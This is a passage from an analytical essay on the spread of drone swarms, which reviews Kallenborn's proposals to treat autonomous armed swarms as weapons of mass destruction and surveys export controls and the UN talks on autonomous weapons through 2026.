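Skeptics can also point to the trouble governments have had with swarms. Samuel Bendett, the CNA analyst, told The Cipher Brief that a swarm has to adapt when battlefield conditions change, and the outlet noted that Ukraine's mass attack on Russian airbases in 2025 still relied heavily on human direction. *On the Horizon* cites the defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn's judgment that Ukraine had seen no true swarms, only drones that people coordinated with the help of software. It later emerged, however, that Ukrainian units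 had been using small swarms since 2024. But those units had the support of a company that had millions of dollars in funding and could test its product in a war.

In *The ungoverned sky*, a March 2026 brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil wrote that autonomous navigation with AI still requires advanced coding, places to test and specialist knowledge. They consider 3D printing a much easier way for extremists to improve their drones. AI tools can supply the coding more readily than the other two requirements. Testing is harder to replace, because a group has to fly its drones repeatedly, lose some of them and avoid notice. The Islamic State could do that in the territory it held, but a cell in a Western city could not, so AI is likely to help the strongest groups first.

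### Enough harm without a swarm

A group may not need a swarm. On October 7, 2023, Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel, according to Paterson and Khalil. On January 10, 2024, the Houthis launched at least 18 drones and three missiles at American ships in the Red Sea. The drones are not known to have coordinated with one another in either attack.

This supports Kallenborn's forecast, because a group that gets what it wants from drones en masse has little reason to attempt a true swarm, which is harder. In June 2025 Kallenborn and Sullivan still described true swarms in non-state hands as a future possibility. They wrote that swarming would necessarily make an attack more costly and difficult, and they advised officials to compare drones with other tactics because "novel does not mean better". They thought a group might still want a swarm because its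 drones could attack from several directions and specialize in different tasks, and because news reports about "killer cartel swarms" would bring publicity.

The same evidence makes the forecast less reassuring, because if swarms add little to what unconnected drones can already do, the lack of a swarm is a poor measure of how dangerous a group is. Kallenborn and his co-authors allowed for this by studying every kind of attack with several drones. A government that waited for evidence of swarming before taking Hamas seriously would have underestimated it.

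### The record to 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Africa. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) compiled records of 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out the most strikes, but it had shown no new capability in over a year. This fits the expectation that groups keep using simple methods that work.

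Lyammouri and Milnes also think, based on their modeling, that a shortage of drones rather than skill probably keeps these groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. Kallenborn and his colleagues assumed the opposite, that drones are easy to get and hard to coordinate. But their example was a buyer ordering online, and supply may be a bigger problem for an insurgency in the Sahara that loses drones in every attack.

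The closest thing to a non-state swarm is an attack by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali. On March 11, 2026, the group sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call this the region's first claimed non-state swarm, but they use the word for any large coordinated launch. They say in a note that the attack does not meet the definitions of the US Department of Homeland Security or NATO, which require drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. It does fit the lowest tier of a US Government Accountability Office scheme. That tier allows central control from one station.

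By Kallenborn's definition, these were drones en masse. Even if all 25 had flown at once, seven pilots flying four drones each could have managed them, and the FLA has a dedicated drone unit. Lyammouri and Milnes say that Hezbollah, Hamas and opposition forces in Myanmar have launched swarms on a similar scale, but they use "swarm" in the same loose sense. Past drone use is also an imperfect guide to future threats. The FLA's predecessor carried out its first documented drone strike in July 2024, two years after the terrorism study appeared, and Lyammouri and Milnes now rank the FLA among the most advanced non-state users of drones in the world.

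Other attacks have required people to coordinate, which is a different skill from making drones coordinate with each other. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, reports that armed drones played a key role when the Islamic State's West African branch attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in October 2025. Cases outside war zones have been smaller. Paterson and Khalil describe a sharp rise in extremist plots involving drones, but the 2024 and 2025 bomb plots they list in the United States, Australia and Belgium involved one drone each. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, also finds that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, which carry little but can have a large psychological effect.

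As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a non-state group using a true swarm. Armed groups usually advertise their successes, as the FLA did, so the absence of a confirmed case is stronger evidence that they haven't used one than it would be for a government. But video of drones arriving together cannot show whether they exchanged information on the way, so observers could overlook a simple swarm or credit a group with one it does not have.

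## What Kallenborn proposed to slow the spread

Kallenborn's advice on slowing the spread of drone swarms changed along with his forecasts. In 2020 he wanted governments to classify the most dangerous kind as weapons of mass destruction, so that they could extend existing treaties and controls to it. By 2024 he assumed that simple swarms would spread. He advised the United States to restrict swarms that could upset the balance of power, and perhaps to share simpler ones with its allies.

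### The case for calling some swarms WMD

The 2020 argument covers only AFADS, armed swarms that move and pick targets without human control. In his Air Force study, Kallenborn compares them with WMD on the harm they can do, the moral objections to them and the way they kill. They kill differently from WMD, using ordinary bullets and explosives instead of disease, poison or radiation, so his case rests on harm and morality.

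The argument about harm is that an army could in principle build a swarm large enough to exceed whatever death toll a government chooses as its threshold for mass destruction. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (Kallenborn, 2020) proposed a working baseline of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. An M67 holds about 180 grams, so the swarm would carry about 180 kilograms. That is far less than a large truck bomb carries, but the danger would come from delivering it to a thousand separate targets.

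Kallenborn distinguishes a swarm from a large number of rifles, which would also pass any threshold, because the swarm's drones coordinate and so count as one weapon. But no army has shown that thousands of armed drones can coordinate in combat.

Kallenborn's moral premise is that AFADS cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The software would have to distinguish a farmer's rake from a rifle, often through smoke, and recognize that a wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually do this better than people, partly because they are expendable and can hold their fire. Kallenborn thought several of Arkin's arguments depended on technology that did not yet exist, but he accepted that it might someday.

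That concession weakens the case for classifying AFADS as WMDs. In his May 2020 article for the Modern War Institute, he calls them "inherently" unable to tell soldiers from civilians, whereas the claim in the Air Force study is only that they will be indiscriminate in the near term. According to the study, warships on the open ocean are also easier to identify than soldiers in a village. By Kallenborn's criteria, an AFADS could stop being a WMD if a software update made it better at identifying targets, unlike a nerve agent, which remains a chemical weapon however carefully an army uses it.

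### What the label would achieve

The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states from placing WMD on the ocean floor or in space, and neither defines the term narrowly. If governments accepted that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) are WMD, both treaties would apply to them immediately. Kallenborn also expected the label to prompt new treaties and a debate about whether an AFADS attack could justify military intervention.

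Critics of the term "WMD" say it helped the Bush administration sell the 2003 invasion of Iraq by blurring the difference between chemical and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn replied that alternatives such as "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) also group very different weapons together and offer no principle for deciding whether a new weapon belongs. He preferred to build on the UN's 1946 definition, which includes future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the existing ones.

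He also cited a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 percent of Americans favored military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent favored it if the government used chemical weapons on its people. He argued that because the question named chemical weapons, people were not merely reacting to the frightening term "WMD." This is a fair answer to the critics, but it gives little reason to think that calling a drone swarm a WMD would affect public opinion in the same way.

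His strongest practical argument is that controls on WMD have worked better than those on other weapons. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty banning landmines. However, armies find landmines useful and may find swarms useful too. Kallenborn wrote that efforts to outlaw AFADS would depend on how much military value states saw in them.

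The larger problem is that the WMD category excludes the swarms most likely to spread. Ukraine's swarms are far below the 1,000-drone baseline, and they would not qualify even if they were much larger, because a person orders each strike. The small surveillance swarms that Kallenborn expects poorer states to acquire would not qualify either. A WMD rule would therefore do little to slow the spread of simple swarms, though it could matter later, because he expects operators to lose the ability to supervise swarms as they grow.

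### Setting a threshold and checking it

Kallenborn proposed a "swarm score" to decide when an AFADS becomes a WMD, since even a swarm with a single armed drone would technically be an AFADS if nobody controlled its targeting. The score would combine the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions, much as firepower scores in war games combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. He did not give a formula. If the score multiplied the number of drones by the explosive weight each carried, 1,000 drones with one grenade each would score the same as 100 drones with ten grenades each, although the larger swarm could reach ten times as many places.

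The score leaves out the enemy's defenses so that governments can compare one swarm with another. It also leaves out coordination and autonomy, so a thousand armed drones following a script would score as high as a thousand that choose their own targets, even though only the second group could be AFADS. Kallenborn acknowledged that a state could evade a limit of 1,000 drones by building a swarm of 999, but he thought the limit would still spare defenders from planning for 10,000.

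Inspectors would have to determine whether a swarm was fully autonomous. Kallenborn suggested using its size as a proxy, based on researchers' estimates of how many armed drones make human control virtually impossible. Investigators could also examine drones that had fallen in battle. In the Modern War Institute article, he also proposed physically isolating firing authorization from other networks and using control systems that require an operator to authenticate.

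He conceded that verification would be very hard because full autonomy "exists primarily in code". A government could show inspectors software that waits for human approval, then install different software in wartime. Wreckage might reveal the change, but only after the swarm had attacked. Counting drones is more practical, though it would miss a small autonomous swarm and could wrongly flag a large one used only for searching.

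Arms-control officials also have not agreed whether to classify swarms as drones, as loitering munitions or as a category of their own. IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Islamabad, points out that traditional agreements cover distinct classes such as drones, missiles and conventional munitions. Kallenborn's WMD proposal would settle the question only for AFADS.

### Keeping swarms from terrorists

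Kallenborn proposed extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to ready-made AFADS and to software that lets drones collaborate or select targets. The resolution, passed unanimously in 2004, obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery from non-state groups. Nicolini likewise argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses.

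The software clause would cover much more than AFADS. Collaboration software can also run a survey company's unarmed quadcopters, and researchers publish many of the basic algorithms. Governments would have to decide which software to restrict, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto the resolution.

The UN Security Council has already dealt with drones without calling them WMD. Resolution 2370 of 2017 and Resolution 2482 of 2019 condemned the flow of weapons, including drones, to terrorists, according to GCSP's *Building Resilience against Terrorist Attacks Involving Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. A UN counter-terrorism official has described the non-binding Abu Dhabi principles and a program on terrorist use of weapons that has helped more than 9,000 officials from 120 countries. This route is easier than amending Resolution 1540 and covers the simple drones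 that terrorists use now.

In 2022, Kallenborn and colleagues recommended measures against terrorist attacks that use several drones. They advised security agencies to watch for groups that buy drones in bulk, look for software to manage several at once, or experiment with drones in general. Agencies would also teach manufacturers and distributors when to report a suspicious customer. Under this proposal, sellers would not have to vet every bulk buyer.

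Sellers' reports of large drone orders could miss a cell that splits its order among several shops, and could flag farmers, film crews and light-show companies that have good reasons to buy many drones. The reports also would not stop a group that gets its drones from a government. They might help more in places like the Sahel, where armed groups are probably short of drones. Interest in swarm software is a more specific warning sign than a large order, but a group that copies the software privately leaves no customer record.

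The three also wanted better protection for airports, critical infrastructure and heads of state. Some drone detectors could follow only one drone at a time, and net guns or trained birds could not stop a group quickly enough. In the United States, only certain federal authorities could operate counter-drone systems, partly because jammers disrupt legitimate signals. This left private sites such as power plants hard to defend. The three suggested that if Congress kept that restriction, the country could build a national network of remotely operated or autonomous defenses. Unlike the warning signs, these defenses would work just as well against drones that do not coordinate.

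### Sharing simple swarms and restricting others

Kallenborn wrote in March 2024 for the Modern War Institute that the United States might want to encourage allies and partners to acquire basic swarms where their spread was "all but certain". The countries could then develop swarms together and agree on responsible ways to use them.

Kallenborn wanted much more caution with swarms that could change a regional or global balance of power. His main example was a swarm that hunts submarines. Nuclear-armed states rely on submarines to survive a surprise attack and strike back, so an enemy that could find those submarines might be tempted to attack first. He suggested multilateral export controls on undersea drones capable of swarming.

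Those controls are more workable than a limit on swarm software alone, because customs officers can inspect an undersea drone. But it is hard to persuade countries to accept them. In his October 2024 brief, Kallenborn lists tracking enemy submarines among the attractions of swarms, so a country that asks others not to buy swarms may well want its own.

Kallenborn's advice to share simple swarms could undercut this restraint. Every ally that receives one gains engineers who understand the software, and enemies will eventually capture some of its drones. He also expects norms to work partly by reducing the number of states willing to transfer the technology, but sharing would increase that number. Much of what an army learns from coordinating fifty quadcopters would help it build a larger swarm.

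There is still a reasonable case for sharing swarms with allies. Britain had already ordered swarms from Elbit's UK branch, so an American refusal might only have sent allies to another supplier. Washington could also supply swarms that require a person to approve each strike and make that requirement a condition of the sale. Sharing on those terms is compatible with a norm against full autonomy but would damage a general norm against armed swarms. Kallenborn's brief is vague about which norm he wants, since he hopes that states will "refrain from massive armed drone swarms" and also supports laws against autonomous weapons.

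He expects norms to reduce demand mainly because large armed swarms may be unreliable. No army wants a weapon that might hit its own side, so he thinks some states could give up such swarms without losing much. But he concedes that a state with a strong military need is unlikely to abstain, and Ukraine began using simple swarms within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion. Norms may therefore restrain the states that were already least likely to use swarms, although having fewer sellers would also slow the rest.

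Kallenborn's remaining proposal is to make swarms less useful by improving defenses against them. He favors joint research on defenses and exporting effective ones to allies. High-powered microwave weapons can disable many drones at once and need only electricity to fire, but he puts the cost of one such system, Leonidas, at about $16.5 million per platform, enough to buy 5,500 drones at $3,000 each. A microwave weapon can fire many times, so the comparison exaggerates the problem, but each weapon protects only a small area and takes hours to set up. Attackers can go around it, and companies are developing materials that absorb microwaves.

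Better defenses would reduce the damage from drone swarms but would not slow their spread, and an attacker might respond by building a larger swarm. However, a government can pay for defenses without its rivals' consent, which is a clear advantage over Kallenborn's other proposals.

### Export controls and what governments have done

Kallenborn argues that export controls work best on established defense companies, which would risk future government contracts by making an illegal sale. He is more worried about start-ups that do not know the rules or cannot check their customers properly, and that may have weak defenses against hackers. University researchers may not realize that their work has military uses, or may collaborate with colleagues in hostile countries. He proposes that governments work with both start-ups and researchers and explain the rules to them.

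Training could prevent careless transfers, but it would not stop deliberate ones. The essential software fits on a thumb drive, and an engineer can take the knowledge across a border without any files or equipment. Controls on physical goods have also failed. Kallenborn cites Iran's Shahed-136 drone, in which 40 of the 53 identified components came from Western countries despite years of sanctions.

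The main agreement on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states voluntarily limit transfers of missiles and related technology. Kallenborn notes that it would apply to swarms of aerial drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms. That threshold covers some large combat drones, but the quadcopters in a simple swarm carry a few kilograms at most. The regime is therefore better suited to slowing the spread of advanced swarms, which he already expects to be slow.

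The United States has been loosening its drone export policy. Kallenborn's brief cites a July 2020 *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was bypassing the regime to sell large armed drones. In August 2026, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that the White House planned to simplify arms export controls so that allies could contribute more to collective security (*США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями*, 2026). The same month, the German trade publication CPM Defence Network reported that Washington wanted to boost drone exports in particular (*Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken*, 2026).

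War has driven much of the recent drone trade. Most American military drone exports in recent years went to Ukraine, and Iran's went to Russia, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). American policy is now closer to Kallenborn's advice to arm allies than to his advice to restrain the spread, although these sales involve drones in general and are weak evidence about swarms.

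China tightened its export controls on August 5, 2026, when it began strict case-by-case reviews of listed drones, components and technologies bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The commerce ministry cited both national security and nonproliferation. Because the rule covers only exports to the United States, it does little to keep swarms from other states and non-state groups.

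China's next set of rules is closer to Kallenborn's proposal. Since November 18, exporters have needed a license for drone autopilots and for some technologies used to develop or produce drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The rules also ease procedures for some products that civilians now use widely, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported (Chen 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). Xinhua's summary does not mention swarming, but requiring licenses for autopilots and drone technologies could make some swarm components harder to obtain.

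When Kallenborn made his proposals in 2020, the US Munitions List, which identifies military goods that need a State Department license for export, already covered drone flight-control systems with swarming capability. A license requirement lets officials refuse a sale, but it binds only those under American jurisdiction. Foreign suppliers can appear quickly, as Ukrainian start-ups such as Swarmer have, so Kallenborn wants controls that many countries apply together.

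### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty against autonomous weapons would ban AFADS even if governments did not agree that they are WMD. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2020, Kallenborn counted 28 countries that had endorsed a complete ban by November 2018. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries supported binding rules of some kind by November 2026. Support has clearly grown, although the two figures measure different demands.

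The talks still produced no commitment to binding rules. On November 21, 2026, after a week in Geneva, the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Farge reports that the United States, Russia and Israel, which all have swarm programs, opposed binding rules.

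Løvold (2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m., the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news reports also describe the outcome as weak.

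It was still a small formal step forward. The experts' previous mandate was only to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind it would be, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. States have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, though any one of them can still block it.

In 2020, Kallenborn read the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, as effectively ruling out armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS). But he warned that the directive was not law, a future administration could easily change it, and its requirement for "appropriate" human judgment was vague. An international treaty would be harder to reverse, but it would not cover simple swarms whose operators choose the targets.

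Farge reports that some observers and former military officials have told governments to consider leaving the convention and negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got their treaty without the consent of the major military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage many countries from building or selling AFADS, but it would probably begin without the United States and Russia.
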